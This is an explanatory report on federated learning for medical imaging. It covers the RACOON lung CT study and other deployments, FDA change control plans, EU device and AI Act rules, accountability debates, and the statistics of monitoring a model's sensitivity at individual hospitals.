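RACOON, a German radiology network, connects all 38 of the country's university hospitals. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (2024), Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues used it to train a U-Net at six of them. The U-Net outlined three findings on lung CT scans: consolidation (lung filled with fluid or tissue), ground-glass opacity (a hazier whitening) and fluid around the lungs. Training ran for 1,000 rounds of one short epoch each. The server gave every hospital equal weight so that a large one would not dominate.

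The researchers compared parallel training with two easier options to see whether it was worth the extra effort. The first was to train a separate model at each hospital, and the second was to average the outputs of those six models. They also averaged the shared model's outputs with those of each hospital's own model. Bujotzek and colleagues give Dice scores for each hospital in the study's preprint.

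| Hospital | Own model | Ensemble of six | Shared model | Shared and own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Essen | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Frankfurt | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Berlin | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Cologne | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Kiel | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Bujotzek and colleagues conclude that federated learning beat the simpler alternatives in every scenario and justified the effort, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Cologne accounts for nearly all of the shared model's average gain. Without Cologne, the hospitals' own models average 0.46 and the shared model averages 0.47. Cologne had the most to gain because its own model had failed almost completely. It also did better with the shared model alone than with its own model mixed in.

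Combining the shared model with a hospital's own model worked better than the own model alone at all six hospitals, which is a reason for a hospital to join. But the gain was only 0.01 or 0.02 at five of them, and each result comes from a single training run.

The plain shared model compares less well with the others when ranked on all four of the study's measures than on Dice scores. It came fourth of five, behind the hospitals' own models, partly because it misjudged the volume of the findings. The combined model came first. The researchers also left out cases where a finding was absent from the reference outline, so models were not penalised for marking disease in healthy lungs.

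Adding hospitals did not reliably help either. Munich, Essen and Frankfurt drew their outlines by hand, while Berlin, Cologne and Kiel corrected outlines drawn by software. When training expanded from the first three hospitals to all six, the shared model's average Dice score at those three fell from 0.46 to 0.44. At the other three, it rose from 0.44 to 0.46, but the edges of the outlines became less accurate.

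A hospital might do nearly as well by staying out of joint training. Among the three hand-drawing hospitals, the researchers trained a shared model at two and combined it with the third hospital's own model. This scored 0.46 on average, against 0.47 when all three took part. Combining the third hospital's own model with an ensemble scored 0.45. These differences are too small to show which option is best, but the ensemble needs no rounds of communication.

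RACOON could in principle supply the comparison with a model trained on pooled data, which FeTS lacked. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* describes a secure cloud in the network where partners can pool datasets. But Bujotzek and colleagues report no such model, so the performance lost by keeping the data at separate sites is unknown here too.

### What went wrong in practice

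Much of the work in these projects had little to do with machine learning. In RACOON, training runs crashed until engineers traced the failures to causes such as nightly backups. When one hospital lost its connection, the run had to restart while machines elsewhere sat idle. Some hospitals restricted internet access so tightly that the team built a version of the software that staff could install offline. Bujotzek and colleagues considered this their most effective solution, and long video calls to talk local staff through repairs their least effective.

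There were problems with the labels because the hospitals had not agreed on a detailed specification beforehand. The researchers detected the two ways of drawing outlines by counting the separate pieces in each hospital's outlines, since the software-drawn ones had more. Other faults became apparent only when the model performed poorly at a site.

The RACOON partners agreed to classify trained models as data that do not relate to patients, which allowed them to exchange weights freely. The EDPS warns against assuming that trained models do not relate to patients.

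Security staff at each hospital had to review the FeTS software, and its open code made this easier. Pati and colleagues describe many emails and calls, and interruptions to training. In the competition, setting up the 32 institutions took several weeks even though they only had to run finished models, while running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor. Problems with graphics processors left five institutions with incomplete results.

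### How many studies involve real deployments

Federations like these are still unusual. In *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, Shi, Li and Cai (2026) reviewed 68 studies from 2019 to 2026 and counted only six (8.8%) that trained across a real distributed network. Researchers divided the data artificially in 34 studies and simulated sites using data from different hospitals in 32. These counts add up to more than 68, so some studies must fall into more than one category. Only 12 studies tested the model on outside data.

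*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a 2026 review of 22 studies that also covers health records, gives a higher figure of nine studies (41%) with real multi-site data. Another five had partly distributed data, and eight relied mainly on simulation. The nine may not all be deployments, because researchers can collect data from several hospitals and train on one computer. Six of the 22 tested on a held-out site or other outside data.

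Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a six-level scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, that runs from simulation to routine operation. Authors would have to state their study's level in one sentence of the abstract. A single level for FeTS would have to cover both the 2022 study, which trained a model across real hospitals, and the competition, which simulated the training and used real hospitals only for testing.

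## Approving and monitoring a shared model at each hospital

To use a shared model on patients outside research, a hospital generally needs one that a regulator has authorised. Authorisation traditionally covers one fixed version, but hospitals often train together so they can keep improving the model as new sites and scanners arrive. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that reads medical images as a medical device. The maker must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining on another hospital's images could easily be such a change, since further training made Gupta and colleagues' mammogram models worse on the images they had learned first.

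The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without applying again. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. The details below follow the December 2024 edition, which has the same three parts.

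### What the maker specifies in advance

The three parts of a plan are a list of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, individually and together. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The last column of the table shows what each of the protocol's four components would involve in parallel training.

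| Component | What the maker describes | With images at separate hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new images and keep test images apart | Each hospital does this out of the maker's sight |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | The server can enforce most of this |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks | Each hospital tests on its own images and returns scores |
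| Updates | How it will install, announce and monitor new versions | Simple with one shared model, harder with one per site |

The test images should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. A federation that recruits every willing hospital would therefore have to keep some of them out of training, as the 71-site brain tumour project did with six.

To test for forgetting, the evaluation must also cover abilities that the change was not meant to affect. The maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original is needed because small losses add up. If each update may lose two points of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the model finds) relative to the previous version, five updates could lose ten points without any of them failing. If a version misses its pass mark and the maker cannot trace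 the failure to something outside the plan, the maker records the result and does not release that version.

The FDA's guidance is advisory, but an authorised plan is legally binding. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that some modifications still require a new application. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

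### What may change after clearance

The FDA considers three kinds of change suitable. A maker may retrain the device on more data of the same type to improve its performance, allow it to accept the same type of input from new sources (such as another make of scanner), or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device's intended use must stay the same.

The agency illustrates the limits with invented products. One analyses photographs of skin lesions taken with a particular camera. Under its plan, the maker could extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification if tests showed equivalent performance. The maker would need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer a version for patients to use themselves. In another example, retraining enables software that detects when a patient becomes unstable to predict instability in advance. The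 maker would have to apply again before claiming this.

Adding a hospital with familiar scanners and diagnoses would probably fit within such a plan. Adding a new make of scanner could also fit if the model's maker had named that possibility. Adding new findings, as Sinhal and colleagues did in three stages with chest X-rays, looks more like a new use.

### A version for each hospital

A plan must state whether the maker will install the same update everywhere or different updates at different sites. For local updates, the maker must describe the conditions that justify them, and the labelling should tell users about the version they have. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows retraining for particular sites, and the maker installs the new model only where it applies.

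Personalisation could therefore fit US rules, but it would require more testing. If 49 hospitals each kept their own normalisation layers, as in FedBN, every round of updates would produce 49 models, each needing evidence that it worked. Ditto would produce 50, because it also trains a shared model.

Labelling is likely to be the harder obstacle. In a second version of the ventilator example, the maker has to use a different reference standard (the method of deciding the correct answer) from the one in its protocol, and the FDA treats this as a departure from the plan. Hospitals can easily depart from a plan in the same way. In the German lung CT project, for example, outlines were drawn in two different ways.

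Continued training also raises the question of who is responsible for changes to the model. The FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that makers set limits on how far such changes can go. But the plan for these changes is the maker's, so a hospital that fine-tuned its copy on its own initiative would be using a model nobody had reviewed. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that they are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A model that several hospitals train together is not clearly a commercial device or a single centre's own model.

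### Measuring performance in use

Regulators clear devices mostly on the basis of tests done beforehand. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, the FDA acknowledged that many devices are evaluated mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. It said performance could worsen when patients, clinical practice, input data or equipment change.

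The FDA asked which metrics hospitals and makers use, over what period, where the data come from, and what result should trigger a closer look. It also asked how people combine expert review with automatic monitoring. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA proposed no rule and said the request was not a statement of what it expects from makers.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it again asked about monitoring after sale. Taylor (2026) reported that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In December, Yesil (2026) reported that the agency had ordered a monitoring system. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices were available by then, and regulators had no central way to track how they performed in use.

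### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, puts software that supports diagnosis, including imaging models used for this purpose, in class IIa or higher. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must therefore examine it before sale. As long as the device is in use, the maker must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on its performance. The maker must also update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes.

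The AI Act classes any AI medical device that a notified body must assess as high-risk. Under Article 10, the device's training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting where the device will be used. Article 72 requires the maker to gather performance data throughout the device's life, including data from the hospitals that use it. Hospitals' duties include monitoring the device and keeping its logs for at least six months.

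As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply to makers of medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028.

Hospitals could show that their combined data are representative without pooling images. Each can count its patients by age, sex, diagnosis and scanner, and a server can add up the counts. Small counts may identify patients, so the hospitals would have to merge or suppress some counts. Showing that the labels contain few errors is harder, because somebody has to look at the images.

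Under the AI Act's counterpart to the American plans, changes to a system that continues to learn do not require a new assessment if the maker specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system on its own takes on the maker's duties. The Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a hospital makes for its own patients, but only if, among other conditions, the hospital does not transfer them to another legal entity. A model that passes between independent hospitals would have trouble meeting that condition.

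### The double black box

Nobody can fully explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. In *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue that joint training makes medical AI opaque in a second way, which they call "federation opacity". Each hospital can inspect only its own data, and the developer can inspect none of it, whereas in pooled training the developer can go back to the images.

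One argument is that joint training weakens accountability. If a hospital contributes poor data, the shared model can learn a false association from it, and patients elsewhere can receive the wrong treatment. The server holds only weights, so it may be impossible to trace the error to that hospital. Nobody can then hold the hospital responsible or deter others from doing the same, and the developer may have to withdraw the model everywhere because it does not know what to repair. Without access to the training images, deliberate sabotage is also harder to detect, and methods that explain an answer by finding the images that most influenced it cannot be used.

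The group can trace an error without seeing images by retraining the model with one hospital left out at a time and checking when the error disappears. With 49 hospitals, this takes up to 49 further training runs, and it may still fail if two hospitals share the same fault. Training records can narrow the search, as with the dental clinic whose loss stayed high, although a hospital with unusual patients can look just as suspicious.

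Studies of federated learning can provide some information about their training data, although Hatherley and colleagues claim they cannot provide any. The brain tumour project published its sites' patient numbers and scanner types, and examined a sample of scans from the site with the worst labels. Hospitals can release summaries, or a few images with permission. But the developer can't check all the data or discover problems that nobody thought to summarise.

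One reply to the argument is that a regulator mainly needs to know whether the model works, and decentralised testing can show that, as it did at the 32 institutions in the brain tumour competition. When a hospital is deciding whether to use a model, such a test is better evidence than a description of the training data. Even perfect documentation of the training data would not have shown at which of those institutions the models would fail.

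But a bad score could come from the model, the scanner or the local labels. The competition's organisers could check the labels only where institutions were able to share scans. Decentralised testing therefore addresses much of the concern about safety but less of that about accountability. It also works only where hospitals have enough cases to test on.

An updated model may give a different answer for the same scan. Hatherley and colleagues point out that the doctor then has no way of knowing which answer to trust, even if the new version is better on average. Because the hospital keeps its images, it can run both versions on old scans, count the disagreements and have a radiologist read those cases. The FDA suggests that makers consider rerunning earlier patients' data in this way and telling users when a difference matters clinically.

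Hatherley and colleagues are also right to ask who will do this work. Hospitals cannot send their images out for cheap labelling, so their own clinicians must do it. FedAvg gives more weight to hospitals with more images, which may also tempt managers to put labelling ahead of patient care.

### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose a model's sensitivity was 90% when the regulator cleared it, and a hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 80% locally. The hospital collects n patients who have the disease and counts how many the model misses. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall to 80%. The usual approximation is

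n = ((1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Misses come in whole numbers, however, and an exact binomial calculation gives 78 patients. The hospital should raise the alarm at 13 or more misses. It would expect about 8 if the model still worked as before, and about 16 if sensitivity had fallen to 80%.

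The chance of noticing drops quickly with fewer patients. Each row of the table uses the lowest threshold that keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5%.

| Patients with the disease | Alarm at | False alarm | Notices a fall to 80% | Notices a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 misses | 1% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 misses | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 78 | 13 misses | 5% | 81% | over 99% |

A small hospital can therefore detect a collapse in the model's performance but will probably overlook a moderate decline. How long it needs to find 78 patients depends on how common the disease is among the people it scans. A chest clinic where one X-ray in three shows tuberculosis would need about 234 X-rays, while a screening programme that finds one case in 300 would need 23,400. Glioblastoma affects 3 new patients per 100,000 people a year, so a hospital serving half a million people would need more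 than five years. The maker may have replaced the model several times by then.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the 90% sensitivity is known exactly, that patients are independent, and that the hospital tests only once. If the hospital had to measure that sensitivity itself in an earlier period, it would need about 157 patients in each period. Ten successive tests on new patients would give a working model a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. If 49 hospitals each tested a working model once, they should expect about two false alarms in total.

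Most importantly, the hospital must know which patients have the disease, including those the model missed. If doctors only follow up the patients the model flags, the hospital never counts the missed cases and the model's sensitivity looks perfect.

Hospitals could add up their missed cases without sharing any images, and six hospitals with 13 patients each would have 78 patients in total. But the combined count would measure the group's average sensitivity, which could hide a failure at one hospital, as it did at two in the tuberculosis study.

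Monitoring the model's output takes less work because it needs no diagnoses. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease and the model wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, it flags 13.5% of all patients at 90% sensitivity. That share would fall to 12.5% if sensitivity fell to 80%, but also if the model were unchanged and the share of patients with the disease fell to 8.8%. A change in the share of patients flagged is therefore a reason to check the model, but does not by itself show that the model has got worse.

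### A screening model meets a new camera

Because no one tracks models centrally, evidence about how a particular model performs at different sites comes largely from studies on collected images, not from routine use. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, tested a finished model on images from new countries and a new camera. The model classifies photographs of the cervix as normal, indeterminate or precancer/cancer. They had developed it on 17,013 images of 9,462 women, taken with two other types of camera. The new images were taken with a Samsung smartphone and showed 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand.

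Differences between cameras affected the network more than differences between countries. When the researchers mapped the features that the network extracted from each image, the images clustered by camera, and those from the six countries were mixed together. A version whose training data included smartphone images from every country except Bolivia also did well on Bolivian women.

The researchers then added smartphone images to the training data in steps and tested each version on 230 other women. The model put 65.7% of the test group in the wrong category with 65 women added, and 27.8% with 350 added. The error rate rose from 46.1% to 55.2% between two neighbouring steps, so some of the differences are noise. The rate of the most serious errors, confusing normal with precancer or cancer, showed no clear trend and was 7.8% with 65 women and 6.0% with 350.

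The final error rate is less impressive than it looks. By subtraction, 149 of the 230 test women had precancer or cancer, so a model that put everyone in that category would have been wrong for only 35% of the women, though it would have made many more of the serious errors. Brazil also supplied 154 of the 219 women with precancer or cancer and nobody in the other two categories, so the retrained model may have partly learned to recognise Brazilian photographs.

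For a manufacturer with a change control plan, moving to a new phone resembles the FDA's skin-lesion example, in which the software performs as well on the new phones as on the old camera. Ahmed and colleagues' model, however, needed images from several hundred more women, and in a federation those images would have to come from clinics that already had the new phone.
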